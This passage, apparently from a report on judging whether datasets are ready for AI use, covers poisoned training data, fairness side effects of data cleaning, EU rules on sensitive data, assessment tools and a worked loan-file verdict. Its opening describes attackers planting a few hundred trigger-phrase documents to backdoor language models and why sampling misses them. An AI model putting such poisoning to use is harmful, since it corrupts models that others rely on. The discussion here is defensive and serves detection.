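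Poisoned documents are harder to deal with because they can be too few to affect any average. An attacker might publish pages that teach a model to misbehave whenever it sees a certain phrase. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a few hundred such documents were enough, and that the number needed hardly changed with the size of the model and its training data. In their tests, the phrase only made the model produce gibberish, and more complex behaviour may take more documents.

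Suppose an attacker got 300 documents into Olmo 3's main training mix of 3.87 billion. Only about one document in 13 million would be poisoned, so a random sample of 10,000 would have less than a 0.1% chance of including any. If the poisoned documents were well written, the quality classifier could score them highly, and the pipeline might then repeat each one up to seven times. Averages and random samples are therefore no evidence that a collection is free of poisoned documents. Provenance is more useful because it lets a developer give extra scrutiny to sites that anyone can edit and to pages that changed just before a crawl.

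### UK government data in language models

The Open Data Institute examined whether language models had learned from the British government's published data. It couldn't retrain commercial models without that data, so it used machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to remove what it learned from chosen material. The researchers applied this to government websites and compared the models' answers to questions that citizens might ask, such as ones about child benefit, before and after unlearning. Majithia reports in *Governments as data providers for AI* that the altered models' answers contained more invented facts, and that answers to niche questions depended most on the government's pages.

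This is reasonable evidence that the pages matter, but weaker than a true ablation. Unlearning can damage a model in other ways and may leave some of the knowledge in place. A useful control would be to make the model forget a similar amount of unrelated text and ask it the same questions.

A separate experiment tested whether models could recall statistics from data.gov.uk, the government's data portal. They gave the right figure in only five of 195 queries, and did not reliably recall even figures that newspapers had reprinted. The ODI attributes the failure to the way the portal publishes its data, because web crawlers don't fully support the catalogue format that points to the files. That is plausible, but the result doesn't prove that the figures were missing from the training data, because models often fail to memorise a number they have seen only once or twice. If publishers used a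 format that crawlers can read, that would fix the problem of missing data but not the failure to memorise it.

### Fine-tuning sets and documents that a model consults

Fine-tuning sets are small enough that many of the row-by-row checks become practical again. Checking 10,000 pairs of instructions and answers at two minutes each would take one person about 330 hours, or two months of work. Checking at least a large sample is worthwhile because each example influences the model far more than a single web page does. Ai2 describes how the company Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual examples used in preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains.

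Format needs checking as well as content. When Olmo 3's developers included special markers for conversation turns before the model was ready for them, its GSM8K score fell from 49 to zero. The model had started printing the markers in its answers, which the scoring software couldn't read. With the same layout in ordinary text, the score was 46.

An assessor also has to know which ability the dataset is meant to improve. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that dialogue-rich writing had an outsized influence on a model's social reasoning. A filter that favours textbook explanations could well remove such writing.

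Retrieval-augmented generation systems search a collection of documents for each question and give the best passages to the model, rather than training the model on the collection. The documents are ready if the search finds the right passage and that passage is current, makes sense on its own and is open to the person asking. An outdated policy does more harm here than in training, because the model may quote it directly, but the owner can fix the problem by deleting one file. The ODI (2026) presented tests of dataset search with 7,000 datasets and 20,000 queries, in which models without retrieval did not work for real searches. Models with retrieval did better, "provided good metadata", but the task remains unsolved.

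The assessor should score the search separately from the answer. Suppose the invented lender builds an assistant for its loan officers and tests it on 100 questions about lending policy. The search puts the right passage among the first five results for 80 of them, and the model answers 76 of those 80 correctly. A better model could answer at most four more questions correctly from the same passages. Clearer titles, dates and sections in the policy documents could help with the other 20 questions, so the lender should start with the documents.

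## How quality, fairness and governance checks differ and conflict

A dataset can be bad because its values are wrong, because it puts some group at a disadvantage, or because nobody had the right to use it. An assessor needs different evidence for each fault, and fixing one can make another worse.

| | Quality | Fairness | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Are the values and labels right? | Do the data represent and label groups acceptably? | May we use the data this way, and are people's privacy and the data secure? |
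| Mainly protects | Whoever relies on the model | Groups that the model might treat worse | People in the data, and rights holders |
| Reference needed | True values | A chosen standard of equal treatment | A law, licence or consent |
| Form of answer | A rate, such as 5% wrong | Several gaps between groups, which may disagree | Usually yes, no, or yes with conditions |
| Who can answer | Anyone with access to the true values | Anyone can calculate the gaps, but the organisation must choose and defend the standard | The rights holder or the person described; a regulator or court in a dispute |
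| Repair | Correct the values or collect new ones | Collect more data, or change the weights or labels | Get permission, or stop using the data |

An assessor can often tolerate a quality fault if its rate is known. If 2% of the incomes in the invented loan file were wrong at random, the lender could estimate the effect on its model and decide whether correcting them was worth the cost. The same low rate would be less reassuring if the errors all came from one small branch, because the model could then misjudge most of that branch's applicants. Some labels, unlike a record of whether a borrower repaid, also have no true value to check against. Whether a comment is "offensive" depends on the definition chosen, much as a fairness verdict does.

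A fairness verdict depends on the groups compared and the criterion applied. The loan file passes the four-fifths rule on repayment rates but fails it on default rates, and more measurement can't settle which result should count. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) describes fairness as subjective and politicised, with a global consensus unlikely, and recommends methods that can work with alternative definitions. Some faults, however, matter under any sensible definition. For example, the chest X-ray training set has no patients under 18, so a model can't learn about children from it.

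High scores on quality and fairness checks can't make up for missing permission to use the data. For example, correcting typing errors in pirated books doesn't make them lawful to keep. Some developers therefore make permission a required check in their software. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies and describes pipelines that automatically block a model without verifiable provenance. Many of the studies propose designs or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic use.

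Some governance checks, however, have answers between yes and no. Privacy risk comes in degrees, and the lender has to decide how much to accept. Permission can also cover only part of a file, as when borrowers from different years saw different privacy notices. A missing permission may be the easiest fault to fix, since a publisher can add a forgotten licence in minutes, while nobody can recover a borrower's income from a form the lender destroyed years ago.

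The law also connects the three checks. EU data-protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 10 of the AI Act will require the data for high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative. A fault in quality or fairness can therefore become a legal fault, but an organisation still needs the right to use data that passes both of those checks.

### Deleting incomplete rows from the loan file

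The quickest way to complete the income column is to delete the 1,000 rows without a true income. Suppose 500 of them belong to group B, instead of the 400 assumed earlier.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Completeness of income | 90% | 100% |
| Rows from group A | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| Rows from group B | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Group B's share | 20% | 16.7% |

The quality score is now perfect, but group B has lost a quarter of its rows and group A only a sixteenth. Group B's share was already too low for the lender's market. The deletion would pass a governance check, and might even improve the result, because the lender would hold less personal data.

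Deletion can also make a fairness measure look better. Suppose 150 of the 500 borrowers deleted from group B had defaulted, compared with 40 of the 500 deleted from group A. Group B's default rate in the file falls from 18% to 14%, while group A's stays at 8%, so the gap narrows from 10 points to 6. The lender's treatment of borrowers has not changed, and a model trained on the remaining rows would probably underestimate the risk for group B.

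The order of the steps matters as well. Before the deletion, weights of 1.5 for group B and 0.875 for group A made the file match the market. If the lender keeps those weights after deleting the rows, group B makes up only 25.5% of the weighted total. The correct weights after the deletion are 1.8 for group B and 0.84 for group A. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) reports a similar effect on one of its two datasets, where correcting for bias before cleaning gave a less fair model than correcting for it afterwards.

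The lender would do better to keep the rows and mark the missing values. Whatever method it chooses, it should compare the groups before and after cleaning.

### Experiments on automated cleaning

*Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) warned that discarding or changing incomplete rows can bias a sample and so affect fairness. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of data cleaning in general, reported in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*. They trained 26,400 models of three types on five datasets (two from the US census, two about credit and one about heart disease). They used the errors already in the data and compared models trained on cleaned and uncleaned versions.

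Missing numbers were replaced with the column's mean, median or most common value, and missing categories with the most common category or a constant that meant "missing". The table gives the share of cases in which these replacements made fairness significantly better or worse. "One attribute" refers to comparisons such as men with women, and "two attributes" to comparisons such as white men with Black women.

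| Criterion | One attribute: better | One attribute: worse | Two attributes: better | Two attributes: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable predictions are equally reliable in each group | 31% | 22% | 52% | 6% |
| The same share of deserving people get a favourable prediction | 15% | 37% | 28% | 22% |
| The groups get favourable predictions at the same rate | 24% | 36% | 22% | 39% |

The same repair can therefore count as an improvement or a setback, depending on the criterion and the groups. The effect on accuracy was clearer, since filling the gaps reduced it in only 13% of cases.

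Most models can't accept gaps in the data, so for the "uncleaned" version Guha and colleagues deleted the incomplete rows from the training data and filled the gaps in the test data. The table therefore compares filling gaps with deleting rows, and doesn't show that models would be fairer if the gaps were left alone. When the groups are defined by one attribute, deletion does slightly better on two of the three criteria.

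Repairing other faults also had mixed effects:

- **Outliers.** Replacing them reduced accuracy in nearly half of the cases. For groups defined by one attribute, it made the share of deserving people with a favourable prediction less equal in 48.7% of cases and more equal in 3.7%. The probable reason is that the detection rules flagged many correct values.
- **Labels.** Flipping the labels that confident learning flagged improved accuracy in over 60% of cases. With one attribute, it made the treatment of deserving people more equal in 81%. But it made the reliability of favourable predictions less equal in 48% and more equal in only 33%.

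The percentages count combinations of dataset, model and method, many of which share the same data, so they are not probabilities for a new file. It is more useful for the lender to know that the choice of method matters. Guha and colleagues examined 60 combinations of dataset, attribute, fault and criterion. In 53 of them, at least one cleaning method did not make fairness worse. In 30, at least one method improved fairness, but only 17 had a method that improved both fairness and accuracy. For missing categories, filling the gap with a constant that meant "missing" improved fairness most often, which supports marking gaps instead of hiding them.

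Guha and colleagues also asked whether data errors are more common among disadvantaged groups. Missing values were more common in these groups in four of six comparisons. The pattern was mixed for outliers and wrong labels, but those results depend on detection methods that may miss the errors typical of smaller groups. One quality fault prevented a fairness check. According to the documentation for the German Credit data, more than 96% of the people in it were foreign workers. This was probably a coding error, so Guha and colleagues removed the foreign-worker column.

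In a later study, *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) tested 15 ways of handling missing values on seven datasets with six types of model, in 29,736 runs. They started with complete data and removed values from 30% of the training and test data, so the true values were known. In some runs, they removed values more often for disadvantaged groups. Deleting incomplete records reduced the quality of predictions, most of all on small datasets. On a dataset of 952 people, the F1 score fell by as much as 0.1 out of 1.

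Filling in missing values mostly left fairness as it would have been with complete data. On a bank's marketing data, for example, the difference between age groups in the share of deserving people identified was about 0.2 with complete data and stayed close to that with most methods. Deleting rows with missing values sometimes reduced this difference. Arif Khan and colleagues explain that people in disadvantaged groups may withhold answers that would count against them, so deleting their rows removes unfavourable evidence.

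The two studies use different baselines, which may explain why they seem to disagree. A plausible reading of both is that filling gaps roughly restores whatever unfairness the complete data would have produced, while deletion can increase or reduce it. The lender therefore can't rely on filling gaps to make its model fair. The later study also used artificial gaps, and real borrowers may have other reasons for not answering.

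Estimating missing values equally well for both groups does not guarantee that a model will treat them equally. Some methods did this, yet the resulting models treated the groups differently.

**Balancing the labels.** *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) warns that randomly discarding rows with the common label may also affect fairness. If the lender kept a random 1,000 of its 9,000 repaid loans, to match the 1,000 defaults, the default rates in the file would rise to about 44% for group A and 66% for group B. The gap between the groups would widen when measured as a difference, from 10 to 22.5 percentage points, but narrow when measured as the ratio of group A's rate to group B's, which would rise from 0.44 to 0.66.

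Some of the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy may come from measuring both on biased data, as Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) argue in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*. Suppose again that staff wrongly recorded 200 borrowers in group B as defaulters. A model that predicted the label every borrower should have had would be 98% accurate against the recorded labels, while a model that reproduced the staff's mistakes would be 100% accurate. Correcting the labels would remove this conflict, but the lender would need evidence of how staff had treated borrowers, and any real difference in default rates would remain.

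### When protection and cleaning remove small groups

Privacy protection tends to reduce accuracy more for small groups because the same amount of noise is a larger share of a small count. In the earlier differential privacy example, each published count of defaults was off by 10 on average. That is 1.6% of group A's 640 defaults, 2.8% of group B's 360, and 28% of the count for a subgroup with 36 defaults.

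In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that training a model with differential privacy reduced accuracy much more for under-represented groups. Their model for classifying faces by gender was less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and private training widened the gap. A model often makes larger errors on groups it has seen few examples of. Private training limits how much each example can influence the model, and this limit reduces the influence of examples with larger errors more. The noise added during training can then outweigh their remaining influence.

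Differentially private training does not always reduce accuracy more for some demographic groups than for others. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), Berrada, De and colleagues started from models already trained on other images, and their private models for chest X-rays showed no larger gaps between groups than ordinary models did. The lender should therefore measure the accuracy loss for each group instead of assuming it.

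Anonymising a table can remove a group altogether. Suppose the lender wants *k*-anonymity with *k* = 5, and its borrowers fall into 500 combinations of age, district and occupation, each with 16 people from group A and four from group B. If the group column is also a quasi-identifier, each set of matching rows from group B has only four rows, so deleting sets with fewer than five would remove all 2,000 rows from group B and none from group A. The lender could drop the group column instead, which would raise *k* to 20, but then nobody could use the table to compare the groups.

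Outlier removal can do the same. Suppose borrowers in group A have lived at their current address for between 10 and 20 years, spread evenly, and everyone in group B for a year or less. The interquartile rule would then flag any value below 1.25 years, which includes everyone in group B and nobody in group A. If group B made up 30% of the file, matching its share of the market, the lower quartile would fall within group B and the rule would flag nobody. Real groups rarely differ this sharply, but the example shows how under-representation can make correct values look like errors.

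Privacy protection also makes quality harder to check. Guha and colleagues note that publishers usually remove identifying details from datasets about people, so researchers can't trace a row to a real person to check it. The lender should compare incomes with payslips before it anonymises the data.

### Testing for bias with data the law restricts

A developer normally needs to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently. The GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. If groups A and B are men and women, the lender needs only an ordinary lawful basis for the column, but if they are ethnic groups, it also needs an exception.

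The AI Act provides such an exception. Article 10(5) originally limited it to developers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and added a broader exception in a new Article 4a, which also covers developers and users of other AI systems and organisations that use high-risk systems built by others. These organisations may rely on it only where strictly necessary to find and correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. The exception does not require them to test for bias.

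Article 4a sets six conditions, on top of the ordinary rules of data-protection law:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits restrict re-use, and the organisation uses state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict, documented controls and a duty of confidentiality.
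4. No other party receives the data or has access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The amendment's preamble says that the exception should be available before the high-risk duties begin, so that developers can prepare. The hypothetical lender could therefore test its model now.

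The change is controversial. The National Law Review reports that, while it was still a proposal, the EU's data-protection authorities asked that such processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary, with a clear scope and robust safeguards. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, includes sensitive data among the areas where the amendment "weakens or complicates safeguards". The final text keeps the strict-necessity test and applies the same six conditions to everyone. But many more organisations may now hold sensitive data, so it could leak from more places.

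Bias can return when the lender retrains its model on new loans, but by then the lender may have followed the deletion rule and deleted the group column it needs to test for bias. It can keep the test code and the results for each group, but it would have to justify collecting the group data again. This limits the earlier advice to keep the group column for testing.

### Alternatives to holding sensitive data

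The first condition requires the lender to consider other data before it relies on the exception. Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records, are useful for checking that the test software works. But if the program was not given the group column, its output can't show how the real groups differ. Anonymised totals, such as the number of approvals and defaults in each group, are enough for many fairness measures, though somebody must have held the sensitive data to produce them.

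A voluntary survey needs far fewer records. Explicit consent is a separate exception under the GDPR, provided that borrowers can refuse without consequence. If 1,000 randomly chosen borrowers answered, about 200 would be from group B, and the lender could measure the 10-point gap in repayment rates with a margin of error of about 6 points. The weakness is that people who defaulted may be less willing to answer.

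The lender could also estimate each borrower's group from a surname or address. Suppose the method classifies 90% of group A and 80% of group B correctly, and its errors are unrelated to repayment. The apparent default rates would be 8.5% and 14.7%, so a true gap of 10 points would appear to be about 6. Legal restrictions may still apply to these estimates, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic can receive the same protection as data which state it directly.

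An independent body could instead hold the sensitive column. The lender would send it coded predictions and outcomes, and get back only totals for each group. Read literally, the fourth condition prevents the lender from handing over ethnicity data that it holds under Article 4a. The independent body would therefore have to collect the data itself, for instance with the borrowers' consent, and would need its own legal basis for matching that data to the lender's records.

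## Tools, thresholds and the final decision

The invented lender now has dozens of results for its loan file and must turn them into a decision. Software can produce many of these results, often with a verdict such as "pass" or "78 out of 100". Before relying on a verdict, the lender needs to know what the software measures and who chose the cut-offs.

### What three packages cover

Panta and colleagues read the source code of deepchecks, AIDRIN 1.0 and Great Expectations and compared each package with their 26 sub-criteria. They rated coverage as substantive if the package had a usable, well-defined version of the metric. They gave lower ratings to checks that have serious caveats, only look for a field name, or have to be written by the user. Together, the three packages substantively covered 10 of the 26 sub-criteria, but none covered more than five, so a team would need at least two packages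 to cover all ten.

Of the packages, deepchecks has the strongest tools for unusual combinations of values and for drift (changes in the data over time), and it is the only one that evaluates trained models. Great Expectations is best at types, schemas and rules for data preparation. AIDRIN has the best measure of class imbalance. None of the packages substantively covers provenance, timeliness or security.

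The count of ten partly reflects the use that Panta and colleagues had in mind. AIDRIN calculates *k*-anonymity, *l*-diversity and *t*-closeness correctly, but they rated this as weak because particle detectors hold no personal data. They say the rating would be substantive where re-identification is a concern, as it is for the lender, so the lender's count is 11. Panta and colleagues made the ratings themselves, and no one has independently replicated them. The ratings apply to releases from 2025. AIDRIN has since added a check of units, more metadata formats and a longer list of metadata fields, so some of its ratings might now be higher.

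Each package also implies its own definition of readiness:

- For deepchecks, data are ready if they will not cause silent failures when a model trains or runs.
- For Great Expectations, data are ready if they satisfy every rule that their owner wrote.
- For AIDRIN, much of the assessment in version 1.0 came down to whether the owner had described the data well.

The loan file could meet all three definitions even if the lender did not have permission to use it as intended. Great Expectations would also pass the 400 false zeros if the lender had not written a rule to catch them.

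Because all three packages work on flat tables, their results apply to the flattened data and may not hold for the original. Suppose the lender condenses each borrower's monthly payments into one column, the average payment. A loan with only three of its 36 payments on record still has an average, so the new column is 100% complete. The lender should check the payment records for gaps before condensing them.

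### How defaults decide verdicts

The loan file narrowly passes deepchecks' class imbalance test, because its ratio of defaulted to repaid loans is 0.111 and the preset minimum is 0.1. With 900 defaults in 10,000 loans, the ratio would be 0.099 and the file would fail.

Those 100 defaults make little practical difference. The lender's test set would have about 176 defaults instead of 196, which would raise the margin of error on a 60% catch rate from 6.9 to 7.2 percentage points.

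The ratio also doesn't account for the number of examples. A file of 100 loans with 10 defaults passes, while a file of a million loans with 50,000 defaults fails. The result can even depend on when the lender runs the check. If at least 110 of the 200 copies in the lender's file were defaults, the file would pass before the lender removed the copies and fail afterwards.

Hou and colleagues tested how much their cut-offs affected the scores of construction datasets. Their framework gives an automated check a score of 1 if at least 90% of the items pass, 0.5 if at least 70% do, and 0 otherwise. They raised the upper cut-off to 95% and lowered the lower one to 60%. The only one of the 76 scores to change was for a sensor dataset at 94.3%, which fell from 1 to 0.5. But 74 of the scores were originally 1, so few results were close enough to a cut-off to change. The loan file's income column,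 which is exactly 90% complete, would score 1 with the original cut-off and 0.5 with the stricter one. Hou and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the underlying value next to the score.

It is better to derive a threshold from the decision the data must support. If the lender wants to know the share of defaults its model catches to within 7 percentage points, and expects that share to be about 60%, it needs at least 189 defaults in the test set. The file's 196 are enough. If there were only 176, the lender could make up the shortfall by putting 21.5% of its loans in the test set instead of 20%, a remedy it would not see from a failed ratio.

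### Automated assessors

The three packages contain fixed checks. A newer approach uses a language model to choose checks for each dataset and write any that are missing. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-DataEVA*, describe such a system for scientific data, which works in five steps:

1. It lists the files and reads their headers without loading all the data.
2. It selects the metrics that apply, so a dataset without labels gets no score for class balance.
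3. It looks up the field's standards, such as the use of kelvin in climate data, and plans what to load and how to score it.
4. It runs an existing tool for each check, or writes a new one.
5. It checks that the tool ran and that the output makes sense, and tries again if not.

Liu and colleagues ran the system on about 80 datasets from six fields. On average, an assessment took 22.5 minutes and cost $7.22. The time fell from about 30 minutes for the first 20 datasets to 17 minutes for the last 20, as the system reused its tools. In a subset of 15 datasets, AIDRIN could not process 8 because of their formats.

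The system's success rate was 89%, but only 33% without the checking and retrying in step 5. The main text defines success as a complete report on a dataset, while the appendix defines it as a valid score on a single check. Under the appendix's definition, a dataset with 15 checks would get a complete report only 17% of the time, assuming each check succeeds or fails independently.

A completed check can still give a wrong score. Nine experts therefore rated the results for 15 datasets without knowing which version of the system had produced them. The full system averaged 4.15 out of 5 for the accuracy of its scores, compared with 3.52 for a version that could not look up the field's standards. This is fair evidence that the lookup helps, but seeing the system's scores may have influenced the experts' opinions. Having them score the data themselves first would have been a stronger test.

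Some of the scores are questionable. The system gave a set of earthquake records 55.2 out of 100 for the distribution of its labels, partly because it contained few large earthquakes. Large earthquakes are also rare in nature, a fact the system had drawn from its reference material. The system's warning that a model might neglect large earthquakes is useful, but the low score makes an accurate record look faulty. Liu and colleagues also support some scores with quotations from published papers. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, scored 99.8 for class balance, but the quotation gives only the number of classes and images, which doesn't show that the classes are balanced.

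REDI, the Oak Ridge program that prepares scientific data, scores datasets before and after processing with its own function, which extends AIDRIN with field-specific measures. In the fusion data, for example, the points had no connections before processing and four each afterwards. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that all four of their test datasets became fully AI-ready. But the score is based on the same steps that REDI performs, so it is almost guaranteed to improve. The function is useful for confirming that each step ran, but it is not an independent assessment.

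AI coding agents can also call REDI's ready-made steps instead of writing their own code. This should prevent some mistakes, such as scaling the training data with averages from the whole file, though Wilkinson and colleagues did not compare the two approaches in an experiment.

### When nobody can see all the data

In federated learning, the organisers cannot inspect the participants' data. *CADRE* (Hiniduma, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the organisers define a metric, a rule and a remedy, which every participant runs locally. If a participant's data do not meet the rule, the program applies the remedy and recalculates the metric. The organisers then receive a report that combines the results.

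The researchers tried this on six datasets with seven kinds of fault, including noise, duplicates, outliers and low anonymity. They had added many of the faults themselves. Nearly all participants met the rules afterwards. The exception was a participant in a breast cancer dataset. All of that participant's patients belonged to one ethnic group, so the program had no second group to balance against.

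This is evidence that the software works, but most of the remedies could hardly fail. Deleting duplicates, for example, is certain to leave none. Some remedies could also do harm. The outlier rule moves any outliers to the limits of the interquartile rule, so in the loan file it would change a surgeon's true income of £90,000 to £72,000. For the noise test, Hiniduma and colleagues added noise to 90% of the data, and the remedy was to remove the noisy records. Removing them all would leave only a tenth of the data.

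Local checks also can't detect a borrower who appears in two lenders' files. The report is meant to contain only combined results, but it includes a plot of a sample of the participants' records. The organisers should check that nobody could recognise an unusual patient from a lone point on the plot.

### Do readiness scores predict model performance?

None of these tests showed whether data that is more ready for AI goes with better AI results. Liu and colleagues measured completion, cost and expert opinion. Wilkinson and colleagues measured speed and agreement with reference data, and the CADRE experiments stopped before training. Hou and colleagues found that reviewers accepted 90.5% of their program's suggested scores, but some of this agreement was easy to achieve because, for example, 81% of the datasets ended up with the same middle score on data balance. Hou and colleagues acknowledge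 that they did not test whether higher scores go with better AI results.

*Which Buildings Are Artificial Intelligence-Ready?* (Jung, 2026) comes closer, though it concerns data that an AI agent consults to answer questions, not training data. Jung defined 76 levels of question about running a building, from reporting a temperature to naming the cause of a fault. A building's ceiling is the share of these levels that its sensor data could answer. In a simulated office, adding sensors raised the ceiling from 7 to 49 of the 76, or 0.64, and the agent's correct answers amounted to 0.62. Jung also asked the agent 331 questions for which the necessary data were missing. It answered only eight, four of them correctly, so the ceiling was a good guide to this agent's limits.

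It was a poor guide to how close other models would come to that limit. Five models tested on the same building and questions had accuracies ranging from 0 to 98.5%. Even the best did badly at distinguishing faults with similar symptoms. A simple rule identified the cause in all four of Jung's scenarios, so the data were sufficient, but the agent named the right cause in only 33 of 80 attempts.

The study also gives a reason to test data before giving credit for them. Jung found that a quarter of the sensor records from eight real buildings were unusable. An inventory would have counted all 104 occupancy sensors as working, even though each had recorded the same value for the whole year.

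To test whether readiness scores predict how well a dataset trains a model, researchers could score 50 datasets meant for the same task, train the same kind of model on each, and compare the models on one test set with verified labels. A useful score would rank the datasets in roughly the same order as the models' results, and do so better than a count of rows. This test should leave out whether the data was used with permission, because a model trained on pirated books can still perform very well. It would be better to test governance scores by whether they predict later disputes and data leaks, and documentation scores could be compared with the mistakes new users make.

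### One score or a profile

A single score has practical advantages. ScienceDB, a Chinese repository, held more than 15 million datasets in January 2026, according to Liu and colleagues, which is too many for anyone to compare by reading their profiles. A funder may want to rank applications, and a buyer may want to write a minimum score into a contract. Rankings can also stay largely stable despite some disagreement about weights. When Jung compared 37 real buildings under 2,000 random sets of weights, at least one pair of buildings changed places in 95% of the sets, but only 102 of the 575 pairs with different scores changed places in any set.

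The main objection to averaging scores is that it can hide a fatal fault. HIGGS, a physics dataset, scored 78 out of 100 in Liu and colleagues' assessment despite getting zero for uniqueness and zero for provenance and licensing. The construction datasets averaged 0.879 out of 1, although the privacy and security criterion applied to 17 of them and 11 of those scored zero on it.

The same thing can happen with the loan file. Suppose the lender's lawyer has allowed trial models but has not yet approved the stated use, and a colleague has answered nine of ten questions correctly from the documentation. One measure for each dimension gives:

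| Dimension | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Stated use not approved | 0 |
| Understandability | Nine of ten questions answered correctly | 0.90 |
| Quality | Income 90% complete | 0.90 |
| Organisation | No loan in more than one set | 1.00 |
| Fairness | Group B has 20% of the rows and 30% of the market | 0.67 |
| Value | AUC of 0.75, halfway from guessing to perfect | 0.50 |

With equal weights, the loan file's overall score is 0.66. If the lawyer approves the use, the score rises to 0.83. An otherwise flawless file that nobody may use would also score 0.83. The loan file would reach the same score today, without approval, if a modelling team gave understandability and quality 40% each and the other dimensions 5% each. Anyone who sees only the overall score can't tell these three cases apart.

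Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them would make the total zero if any score were zero, but the total would still depend on how the lender scaled each measure and would not show what to fix. A funder or buyer who needs a single number should first set minimum requirements, such as a valid licence, and rank only the datasets that meet them.

### The verdict on the loan file

With a profile, the lender can compare each result with what the use requires. Suppose the lender's present method of judging applicants has an AUC of 0.70, and that its application records show the refusals described earlier. Its profile might then be:

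| Item | Result | Required for the stated use | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Trial models only | Approval for use on applicants | No |
| Access | Eight of 14 accounts unexplained | All accounts authorised | No |
| Documentation | Nine of ten questions answered correctly | At least nine | Yes |
| Income | 10% missing, all marked | Same marking for new applicants | Yes |
| Test labels | Not compared with payment records | All compared | No |
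| Split | By date, after removing copies | No loan in two sets | Yes |
| Test defaults | 196 | At least 189 | Yes |
| Group B | 20% of rows | 30%, or weights to match | Yes, with weights |
| Refused applicants | No outcomes for 29% of applicants | Evidence on all kinds of applicant | No |
| Value | AUC of 0.75 | Above 0.70 | Yes |

Software could fill in much of this table, but a person should make the decision. Panta and colleagues would let AI agents summarise results and recommend what to do, but not approve anything or quietly waive a failed check.

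The lender also needs a rule for choosing between "ready with conditions" and "not ready". A condition should be something the lender can comply with while it uses the model, such as applying weights or reporting results for each group. Anything that has to happen before the model is used makes the data not ready. By this rule, the verdict is:

> **The file is not ready for the stated use.** The lender has no approval to use the model on applicants. Eight accounts that opened the file remain unexplained, and nobody has compared the test labels with the payment records. The file has no outcomes for 29% of applicants, including 52% of those from group B, so the lender cannot tell how well the model would judge them. The head of lending is responsible, with the lawyer deciding on permission, the security team tracing the accounts and the data team checking the labels. The next review is on 1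 March 2027, or earlier if the lender changes the file or the intended use.

The lender could resolve the first three problems by the review date. Collecting the missing outcomes will take much longer, because any trial loans to refused applicants would first have to be repaid or default.

In the meantime, it could propose a narrower use, in which the model advises only on applicants the current rules would accept. Once the first three problems are resolved, the file would probably be ready for that use with conditions. The lender would have to keep the weights for group B but recalculate them for the narrower population, report errors separately for each group, and not use the model's estimates to relax its current rules.
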